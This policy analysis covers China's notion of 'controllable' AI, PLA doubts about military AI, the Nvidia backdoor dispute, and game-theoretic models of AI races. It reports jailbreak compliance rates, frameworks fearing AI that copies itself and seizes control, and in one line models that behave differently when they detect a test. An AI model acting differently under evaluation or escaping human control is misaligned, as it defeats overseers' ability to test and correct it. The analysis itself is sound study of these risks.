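The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the government promises to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Just before this, it lists risks such as lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and strains on law and international relations. "Controllable" therefore covers how society copes with AI as well as how a machine behaves.

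The plan later calls for applications that are "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*). *Anquan* means both safety and security, and in technology policy the full phrase had come to suggest equipment that foreigners could not spy through or switch off. In 2014 regulators told banks that 75 per cent of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019. Foreign suppliers took this as an order to buy Chinese products, and the regulators suspended the rules in 2015 after American protests.

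A related phrase, *zizhu kekong*, is less ambiguous because *zizhu* means self-reliant. In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, President Xi Jinping used *kekong* in both senses, calling for self-reliant AI hardware and software and for AI that is safe and reliable. An English reader who sees both translated as "controllable" could easily take them for the same demand.

TC260, the committee that writes China's cyber security standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in 2024 to "effectively prevent and defuse AI safety risks". The risks it lists include that a future AI could copy itself and try to seize control from humans, and that foreign governments could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

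China released a revised AI safety governance framework in September 2025. China Daily (2025) reported that it added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, with an addendum requiring ultimate human control and value alignment. In the same article, Hong Yanqing, a cyber security professor, explained that AI must not escape control in ways that threaten human survival. The official statement, included in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, refers to a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" ecosystem. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing Chinese concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, while the Party remains focused on what information AI produces. They describe the framework as a roadmap for standards, so its effect depends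 on the standards that follow.

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, set out the political sense of control. Services open to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert the state. To test this, a technical standard of February 2024 requires developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. It may also refuse no more than 5 per cent of sampled questions that it should answer, so a model that refuses everything would fail.

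This is more precise than the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which has no pass mark. But the rules cover only services for the public, so they don't apply to models the PLA uses internally.

Models that pass the political test can still be easy to misuse. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese models lag behind American ones in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. In September 2025 the US government's centre for AI standards reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre has an interest in unflattering results for a Chinese competitor, but the gap is very large.

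Leading AI researchers in China are building safety institutions, so CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) is too sweeping when it calls the country's AI safety culture deficient in spite of its regulations. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the new China AI Safety and Development Association a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI, but say the association faces substantial obstacles at home.

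### What Chinese military experts worry about

The PLA calls its adoption of AI "intelligentization". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission that commands the PLA, described it as a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, but many of the people who would have to implement it are less confident.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. He concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, defence industry staff 16 and civilian academics 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

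The experts often complain that nobody can explain a neural network's decisions, so commanders may not trust its recommendations. Some doubt that people can fully control AI systems, and fear that losing control of one could escalate a crisis. They also expect false alarms, attacks on civilians or friendly troops, and automation bias. An American officer who remembered the Patriot missile system shooting down friendly aircraft would share most of these concerns.

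Data is a problem more specific to China, which has not fought a war for over four decades and so has little combat data for training AI. Exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy add that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Even data from a real battle might be hard to use, because deception and confusion would make it difficult to label correctly.

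Communications are another weak point, because an enemy can jam radio links and radio hardly works underwater. Some of the experts therefore want drones to be more autonomous, although that would make them harder to recall.

Testing might settle some of these doubts, but the authors say that China lacks adequate standards for testing intelligent weapons, that tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and that nobody can test a weapon in every situation where it might be used. Some want manufacturers to test each component before linking it to others, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

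Bresnick's method probably makes Chinese experts look more worried than they are. He searched for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so he was likely to find authors who think about escalation. He then focused on those who discussed obstacles and examined the other 71 of the 130 articles less closely. But censorship may have suppressed harsher criticism. Bresnick also warns that many authors would not know about secret projects and that he cannot say how much influence any author has.

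CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, a summary of Bresnick's later work, reports that many Chinese experts fear "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, perhaps even to nuclear war. Yet the writers in his study mostly favour building AI weapons, which they see as the PLA's best chance of winning. Most also think the United States is ahead. American officials worry about falling behind China, so each side has a reason to hurry that the other would consider mistaken.

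### Why the Party needs predictable weapons

Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that "the Party commands the gun", and the PLA still belongs to the Party rather than to the state. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission. Political commissars serve alongside commanders, and Party committees within units make the major decisions.

If an autonomous Chinese drone boat misread a manoeuvre and fired on a Taiwanese patrol vessel, any government would regard it as a dangerous accident. For the Chinese Communist Party, it would also mean that software had used force without permission on the issue of Taiwan, where the Party guards its authority most closely. The Party keeps officers obedient through political education, surveillance and control over their promotions, but these methods do not work on a neural network.

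An unpredictable system also makes it harder for the Party to assign blame. A Party committee can punish a commander who ignores an order, but if he follows a machine's recommendation that nobody can explain, the blame may fall on the committee for approving the machine. Its members then have a personal reason to keep AI away from decisions that could go badly wrong.

But the Party's distrust of its officers also makes AI attractive. PLA publications have complained for years of the "five incapables", a term for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends a course of action could make up for some of these failings. AI could also let leaders in Beijing watch a distant unit more closely and leave fewer decisions to the officer in charge.

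Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making may prevent it from making good use of AI that supports decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew takes 20 minutes to identify a target and 30 minutes to get approval from above. AI that cuts identification to two minutes shortens that step by 90 per cent, but it shortens the whole process by only 36 per cent, from 50 minutes to 32. To save more time, the PLA would have to let junior officers or the machine decide, and the Party has political reasons to refuse both.

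Political control could matter even more if AI became much more capable. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues that the Party has made artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, a top priority. Success would tie these models to the Party's system of government and shape how China aligns, uses and exports them. Chan disagrees, telling Congress that Chinese policymakers want useful applications in factories, hospitals and government offices rather than AGI. Some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and a government can fund a long-term project while caring mainly about applications. Chan's reading fits the national plans better, because most of the 2017 plan is about using AI across the economy.

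### Checking Rosenblatt's claims about China

In his June 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Rosenblatt used China to support his argument that alignment brings national power. Some of his four claims about China are better supported than others.

China's 2017 AI plan only partly ties controllability to geopolitical power. One sentence calls for China to occupy the "technological commanding heights" and for applications to be secure and controllable, but the plan treats these as separate aims. Its discussion of international competition never claims that better control would make China stronger, and the passage on "safe, reliable, and controllable" development is about limiting harm.

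Rosenblatt was wrong to write that in January 2025 China had established an $8.2 billion fund for "centralized AI control research". The fund that matches this date and amount is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which registered on 17 January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. Its registered business is equity investment, investment management and asset management, with no mention of research, alignment or control.

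The AI fund's purpose is clearer from its main backer. Nearly all its money came from the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which finances the Chinese chip industry. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the Big Fund's first phase supported the chipmakers SMIC and YMTC, and that the government put in 344 billion yuan in 2024 to increase production of AI chips and the machines that make them. The AI fund is about 17 per cent of the size of the Big Fund's latest phase and is meant to buy stakes in AI companies.

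Rosenblatt may have seen "controllable" used to mean independent of foreign suppliers and taken it to mean aligned. The fund does support that independence, because a stronger domestic industry makes China harder to cut off. Some of its money could also reach companies that do safety work. But the fund's registration does not support the idea that China is outspending the United States on alignment, and Rosenblatt used it as evidence of that kind of race.

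He also wrote that Chinese military doctrine treats controllable AI as strategically essential. Many Chinese military writers do want controllable AI, but Bresnick points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The articles Bresnick read are a debate among specialists, and calling them doctrine overstates their authority. Bresnick's table of expert concerns has eight entries for explainability and two for controllability, though the number of entries is a crude measure and he suggests that controllability may be the more important worry.

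Rosenblatt's remaining example was Ernie, a model made by the Chinese company Baidu. He noted that it follows "core socialist values" and had reportedly beaten ChatGPT on some Chinese-language tasks. Baidu announced such results in June 2023, citing a Chinese newspaper's tests. These results don't show that political obedience improved the model, because the government did not finalise its rules on socialist values until July, and a Chinese company has an obvious advantage in Chinese text.

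By July 2026, Rosenblatt was arguing instead that Party supervision slows Chinese AI down. Chan puts Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier, but he attributes the gap to shortages of computing power and capital. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, while Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. Supervision may add to the gap, but these shortages could account for most of it.

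### What the PLA buys and shows

If worries about control held the PLA back, its purchases should show some sign of it. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024, then read a large subset of those about command, intelligence and targeting.

The PLA made ambitious requests for software that predicts political events from news and social media, tools that detect ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. It often wanted the work done within three to six months. Hegseth gave his seven AI projects six months to produce a first demonstration, so at this stage the PLA seems to be in at least as much of a hurry as the Pentagon.

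Most of these requests were not for finished weapons, which would be hard to test properly in three to six months. Their budgets were small, and Probasco and colleagues think that many were experiments from which the PLA expected little. They found no requests for major weapons systems. The records don't show whether anything worked or whether the PLA adopted it. A cautious army and a reckless one could order the same cheap prototypes, and the difference would appear only when they chose which to use in combat.

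Some of the PLA's requests were for AI that would help it maintain control. It wanted tools to find backdoors in computer systems, which helps protect its command authority from foreign intruders. It also wanted software to monitor mobile phones and score people by the risky websites they had registered on. The requests don't always specify whose phones, but they might well have included soldiers'. In that case the PLA was buying AI to control its own personnel, and the software's reliability would matter to anyone it wrongly reported.

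Other PLA requests work against the goal of independence. The PLA asked for advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for language models trained on American hardware, such as DeepSeek's. At least some of its buyers preferred a stronger foreign chip to a weaker Chinese one. The NSA reportedly made a similar choice when it used Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban.

The PLA is also looking for suppliers beyond the traditional defence industry. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA draws on civilian AI to modernise faster. Contract awards would be better evidence of adoption than requests, although they prove only that the PLA agreed to pay for something. CSET's *In The News* lists a study of 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years.

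Public displays show that the PLA wants uncrewed weapons and can build them, but not how much autonomy it gives them. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the military parade of September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft built to fly beside piloted jets. The PLA had already shown rifle-carrying robot dogs during an exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. But a vehicle needs hardly any autonomy to drive past a reviewing stand, and soldiers can steer a robot dog by remote control.

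China's diplomatic position leaves it plenty of room to deploy autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can stop once it has started. In 2022 it distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. Under these definitions, a working off switch can move a weapon from the category China would ban to the one it would permit. Making autonomous weapons more controllable would therefore make it easier for the PLA to justify deploying them.

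Concern about control probably slows the PLA where it would have to give a machine authority over force, because military caution and Party politics both discourage doing so. It seems to have had much less effect on experiments, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Poor data, scarce chips and weak communications could explain slow adoption just as well, and the PLA would still face all of them if it solved its control problems. There is no clear public case of the PLA holding back a finished weapon because it was not controllable enough, though the PLA would be unlikely to announce one.

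### Nvidia and the off switch in someone else's hands

An off switch makes a system easier to control for whoever holds it, but a state that suspects a foreigner holds the switch will see it as a threat. China applied this reasoning to American chips in the summer of 2025.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with American export controls. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and provide documents. It pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

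The worry had some basis in American policy. A bill introduced in May 2025 would have required advanced chips to include location verification, so that officials could catch smugglers. The White House recommended exploring such features in its AI Action Plan, eight days before the summons. A country that expected to fight the United States would want neither location verification nor a way to switch its chips off, though the two are different capabilities.

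Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer published a longer denial, arguing that a deliberate kill switch would be a gift to hackers. This is a good argument, because an enemy who found the switch could use it too. But a foreign government cannot rely on a company's denial, since a well-hidden backdoor is very hard to detect and the company's own government might order it to keep quiet.

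The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. Like Michael in his warnings about Anthropic, it treated a power the supplier might have as a danger without showing that the supplier had it. This can be reasonable, because a state may get no second chance if a weapon's components fail on the first day of a war. But a standard this low would let a government exclude any foreign supplier it disliked.

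China also had a commercial motive. In August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, which helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. According to Chan, domestic chips supplied nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. American export controls caused much of this shift, and Chan thinks they may speed up Chinese chip development in the long run. Each government has thus given the other a reason to avoid its products. As a result, China has more control over its chip supply, but its chips are still much slower than Nvidia's best.

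### National models as insurance

States friendly to the United States have begun to ask similar questions. In March 2025 the American government suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week and cut off Ukraine's access to a government service for commercial satellite images. European politicians then asked whether the United States could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon said the aircraft had no kill switch, but they depend on American spare parts and software updates, so the United States could ground a fleet by withholding them.

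Suppose a foreign AI model fails at 5 per cent of an army's tasks and a national model fails at 10 per cent. If there is a chance *q* that the army loses the foreign model for a whole war, and so fails at every task, its expected failure rate with that model is 5 per cent plus 95 per cent of *q*. The national model becomes the better choice once *q* is above about 5 per cent. If the national model failed at 30 per cent of tasks, *q* would have to exceed about 26 per cent. A small country with weak AI companies may therefore be better off with a foreign supplier it does not entirely trust.

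France has gone furthest in Europe towards a national AI model for its armed forces. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI, which gives the armed services and related public bodies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The ministry also has its own AI agency and a classified supercomputer near Paris. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French firm Orange won the contract to build that computer. France can decide how the models behave and who may use them, but it still needs foreign hardware to run them.

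Britain relies more on buying American technology and operating it at home. In September 2025 its defence ministry signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a system that keeps sensitive data in Britain and can run without an outside connection. The government has also set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. The Google arrangement should prevent a sudden cutoff like the one Michael feared from Anthropic. It gives less protection against a slower cutoff, in which Google stops sending security fixes or better models.

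India worries about China as well as the United States. It has barred manufacturers of its military drones from using Chinese parts, and early in 2025 it cancelled orders for 400 drones that contained them. In January 2025, its finance ministry told staff to keep both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The government's IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, pays for computing power and for models trained on Indian languages. India apparently does not assume that a model is safe because it is Indian, since in October 2024 it published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI for its armed forces, with reliability and robustness as the first principle.

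The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also mattered to allied governments. A European ministry using Claude would have learned from the Pentagon's threats that Washington might be able to force Anthropic to remove the model's limits on surveillance. It would also have seen the American government try to cut a leading supplier off from much of its business within days. British officials saw an opportunity in the dispute, and the Financial Times reported in April 2026 that they were trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London. Expansion there might bring jobs and expertise, but Anthropic would remain under American jurisdiction.

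Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper way to guard against a cutoff, because no supplier can switch off a copy on a ministry's own computers. Chan notes that Chinese companies have made such models popular around the world, including in Silicon Valley. But a downloaded model keeps the political training its developer gave it and any backdoor hidden in it, so the ministry would have to do more of its own testing before trusting the model with anything important.

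## How the prospect of control changes the incentive to race

A state that has secured its own chips and models must still decide how fast to develop them, partly based on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers usually study such decisions with game theory. They assign each outcome a number and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A game-theoretic model can show which assumptions lead to a race and whether better control over AI makes one more likely, though it can't predict what China will do.

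### Teams that trade safety for speed

Most later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, so more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

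A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The race is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes up to the point where these two are equal, which is

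*s* = Δ / *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 over a bitter rival (*e* = 1), the leader sets its safety level at 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Against a milder rival (*e* = 0.5), it sets its safety level at 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's, not even their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

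| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity and extra teams make the race more dangerous and, surprisingly, so does information about rivals' progress. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a good reason to cut corners, but without that information it can't tell whether cutting them would make any difference. This result assumes that even the smallest lead decides the race. If a small lead only improves the odds of winning, open information can make a race safer, because states that discover they are far apart compete less.

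The formulas also imply that if better control halved the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. For two bitter rivals who each know only their own capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 33 per cent to 8 per cent. Making safety slow teams down less always helps in this model, but only because every team is already racing and none can choose to wait.

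### Safer technology, used sooner

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Their knowledge passes through three levels, and at the third the technology is perfectly safe. Before then, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is always less than 1.

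In one example, enmity is only 0.3, one state starts a step ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 per cent, both states wait at first, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

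If safety research cuts that risk from 22 per cent to 16 per cent and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent. Further research would lower that chance again. But it would still be slightly above 5 per cent even if the powerful version became almost as safe as the weaker one, because both states would be using the powerful version from the start.

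This is the same risk compensation seen in the Munich taxi drivers, but here each state's risk-taking also puts pressure on the other. Stafford and his co-authors assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so the effect doesn't depend on panic.

The paper applies its result to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from deploying fully autonomous robotic weapons because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead while the remaining risk is still substantial. The paper suggests that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough, or work on making a weaker version safer to give states an alternative. The first suggestion would be hard to follow because nobody knows where the thresholds lie for a real weapon. Waiting would also leave everyone without the method's protection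 in the meantime.

The prospect of control adds less to the incentive to race when the rivals are bitter enemies. Such states are often willing to deploy dangerous systems already, so making those systems safer mostly reduces the danger. If the United States and China are hostile enough to deploy risky systems anyway, control research is more likely to help than it would be between friendlier rivals.

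*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. When enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology works fairly well, the laggard may gamble by cutting corners, because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk. A laggard too far behind to win waits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. People in an idealised game are a poor substitute for governments with advisers and intelligence services, but the finding is relevant to American export controls, which try to keep China behind. These controls might make China more reckless if its chips are too weak to win safely but good enough to compete.

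### A race with invented numbers

A simpler game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the chance of control affects whether states race. Two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, and *c* is the chance that the winner can control what it builds. A state gets 100 if it wins and keeps control, and −60 if its rival does. If control fails, both get −200. If both hold back, both get 20. A state that races alone is certain to win, and if both race, each is equally likely to win.

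| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 300*c* − 200 | 220*c* − 200 |
| Hold back | 20 | 140*c* − 200 |

The first entry is 100*c* − 200(1 − *c*). When both states race and control holds, each has an even chance of 100 or −60, which averages 20. The expected payoff when both race is therefore 20*c* − 200(1 − *c*), or 220*c* − 200. A state that holds back against a racer gets −60 if the racer keeps control.

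If the rival races, racing is better by 80*c*. If the rival holds back, racing beats the 20 from mutual restraint only if *c* is above about 0.73. Below that, the game is a trust dilemma, in which restraint is stable as long as each state expects it of the other. Above that, until *c* reaches 1, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

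Better control can therefore leave both states worse off. Suppose they are holding back when *c* rises from 0.70 to 0.75. Restraint stops being stable, both race, and each state's payoff falls from 20 to −35. If they had already been racing, the same improvement would have raised each payoff from −46 to −35. Whether control research helps in this game depends on whether restraint was a real possibility before control improved.

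Restraint becomes fragile well before the game changes. A state that is unsure about its rival has to weigh what it would lose by racing alone against what it would lose by holding back against a racer. It should hold back only if it is confident enough in its rival's restraint:

| Chance of control | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 60% | 55% |
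| 70% | 85% |
| Above 73% | No amount is enough |

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works through nearly the same game, with mutual restraint worth 0. It points out that the switch from one dilemma to the other depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, not on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the risk reaches 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, a risk of 1 per cent is enough.

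Fear of losing still matters, because the worse losing would be, the more a state must trust its rival before holding back. If the harm from losing to the rival were 160 instead of 60, a state with a 60 per cent chance of control would need to be 66 per cent confident that its rival would hold back, instead of 55 per cent.

So far, *c* has been the same however many states race, but rivalry probably lowers it, because two racers have less time for safety work than one. Suppose *c* is 0.8 for a lone racer and 0.5 when both race. A lone racer now gets 40 and two racers get −90 each, while a state that holds back against a racer gets −88. If one state races, the other now does slightly better by holding back, because joining would make a catastrophe much more likely. But each state still does better by racing alone than when both hold back, so mutual restraint won't last either.

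Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the two stable outcomes, one state races and the other gives way. Each state would rather be the one that races, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never slow down, whether or not that is true.

Holding back beats racing against a rival that races only if rivalry cuts the odds of control from 80 per cent to below 51 per cent. Even then the advantage is just 2 points, so a state should hold back only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that its rival will race. If both states are less sure than that, both race and end up with the worst outcome.

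In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a fuller model. They put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 15 per cent, based on expert surveys, and measure the harm of a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. In one case, two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and think the winner takes everything. By the paper's formulas, they race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the states are unequal, the leader may pause for safety while the laggard races to overtake it.

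If better control cut the risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the model's first threshold would rise to about 2.9. Two states that considered a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win was good would then move from a trust dilemma to a race. The second threshold would fall to about 5.2, because a safer race in the model is also slower, so a state that pauses falls less far behind.

### The Manhattan Trap

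Katzke and Futerman argue that a real race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, partly because loss of control is more likely if the racers are right that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or interfere, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage therefore requires a very sudden leap in capability. Control methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on the new one, and its builders would have little time to replace them. In the illustrative game, anyone who believes the prize is as large as 100 should also expect *c* to be low.

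This is a good reply to people who assume both a sudden leap and reliable control. But it shows only that control would be harder, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely losing it would be. That likelihood affects the decision to race in one of their own examples. The United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as human extinction. A state that cares only about survival would build the superintelligence, because the 10 per cent risk of losing control is lower than the 20 per cent risk that China builds one.

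The United States would hold back in that example only if it put China's chance below 10 per cent. If its own odds of control rose to 99 per cent, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Here too, the better a state expects its control to be, the more certain it must be about its rival.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about trust. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. It gives a lone racer 0 and its restrained rival 2, but these two payoffs look transposed, since as printed they make holding back the better reply to a racer, which contradicts the text. With the two swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same, so a treaty could work with quite imperfect monitoring. But the threshold is this low because the table makes mutual restraint worth ten times as much as a mutual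 race. A government that doubted this would want much better evidence that its rival would hold back.

They also describe two dangers that control would not remove. A rival might attack the project before it was finished, and whoever commanded a controlled superintelligence could use it to overpower their own country's institutions. If these dangers reduced the value of a controlled win from 100 to below 20, restraint would stay stable in the illustrative game even with perfect control. The alignment research Rosenblatt wants could not weaken this part of the argument, but it might be weaker for leaders who expect to hold the new power, because they may not count the second danger as a cost.

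### When rivals disagree about the odds

In the games so far, both states see the same odds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) state this assumption openly in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, where two countries have the same information and the same perceptions of the benefits and risks. The countries tend to accelerate when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when they think the reverse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, extends a model to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But if only one government believes in a risk, that risk won't restrain the other.

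Suppose that in the illustrative game one state thinks *c* is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.5. The optimist expects 70 from racing alone and only 20 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. The pessimist would hold back if the optimist did. Because the optimist races, the pessimist expects −90 from racing and −130 from holding back, so it races too. The optimist's estimate therefore leads both states to race, even though the pessimist thinks the race has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe.

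If the pessimist is right, the optimist has made a serious mistake, because racing alone is really worth −50. With more competitors, it becomes more likely that at least one will make such a mistake. If each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that *c* is above 0.73, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two competitors and 65 per cent with ten.

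Those who are optimistic about controlling advanced AI may also be the fastest to develop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that developing it without regard for safety is quicker and easier, so the least careful may succeed first. They think officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

This objection greatly narrows the cases the Manhattan Trap covers, but it doesn't refute the argument, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational and well informed. Two rational governments could still disagree about *c*, since the evidence is poor and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A dramatic public failure might lead both governments to a low estimate, which would favour restraint, while a long run of good behaviour could lead both to a high one.

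A false belief that AI can be controlled is enough to start a race. A government that wrongly believes its developer has solved the control problem has the same incentive to race as one whose developer really has solved it, but it is far more likely to lose control of its AI. States would be safer if researchers could measure control reliably, even if the measurements showed that control was weak.

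### What the models leave out

Except for *Racing to the Precipice*, these models focus on two competitors. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more competitors, a pause would be stable in fewer cases. They also note that their race ends when someone builds superintelligence, whereas in reality the loser might go on to build its own. If two systems each independently had a 90 per cent chance of staying under control, the chance that both did would be only 81 per cent.

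Private companies are a larger omission. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide development, but companies build the frontier models and compete with others in their own country. Each company badly wants to win, even though the US government may not much care which American company does. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. If so, rivalry between American companies could lower the odds of control even if China held back.

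The illustrative game also assumes a single decisive prize and a shared catastrophe. Most of the military AI that states buy today involves neither. A slightly better targeting system gives a modest advantage that rivals can copy, and if it fails, the army using it and the people nearby suffer most of the harm. Suppose a failure cost the racing state 50 and its rival nothing. Racing alone would then beat restraint once the probability of control passed 47 per cent, rather than 73 per cent. Fear of losing control should therefore restrain a state much less when it buys drones than when it considers building superintelligence.

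Finally, leaders may misjudge the competition they are in. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even when those beliefs are wrong. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, openness makes teams take less care over safety. Both could be right, because Kreps is worried about states stumbling into conflict and the model covers only laboratory accidents. A government that opened its laboratories to inspection might lower the risk of conflict while raising the risk of accidents.

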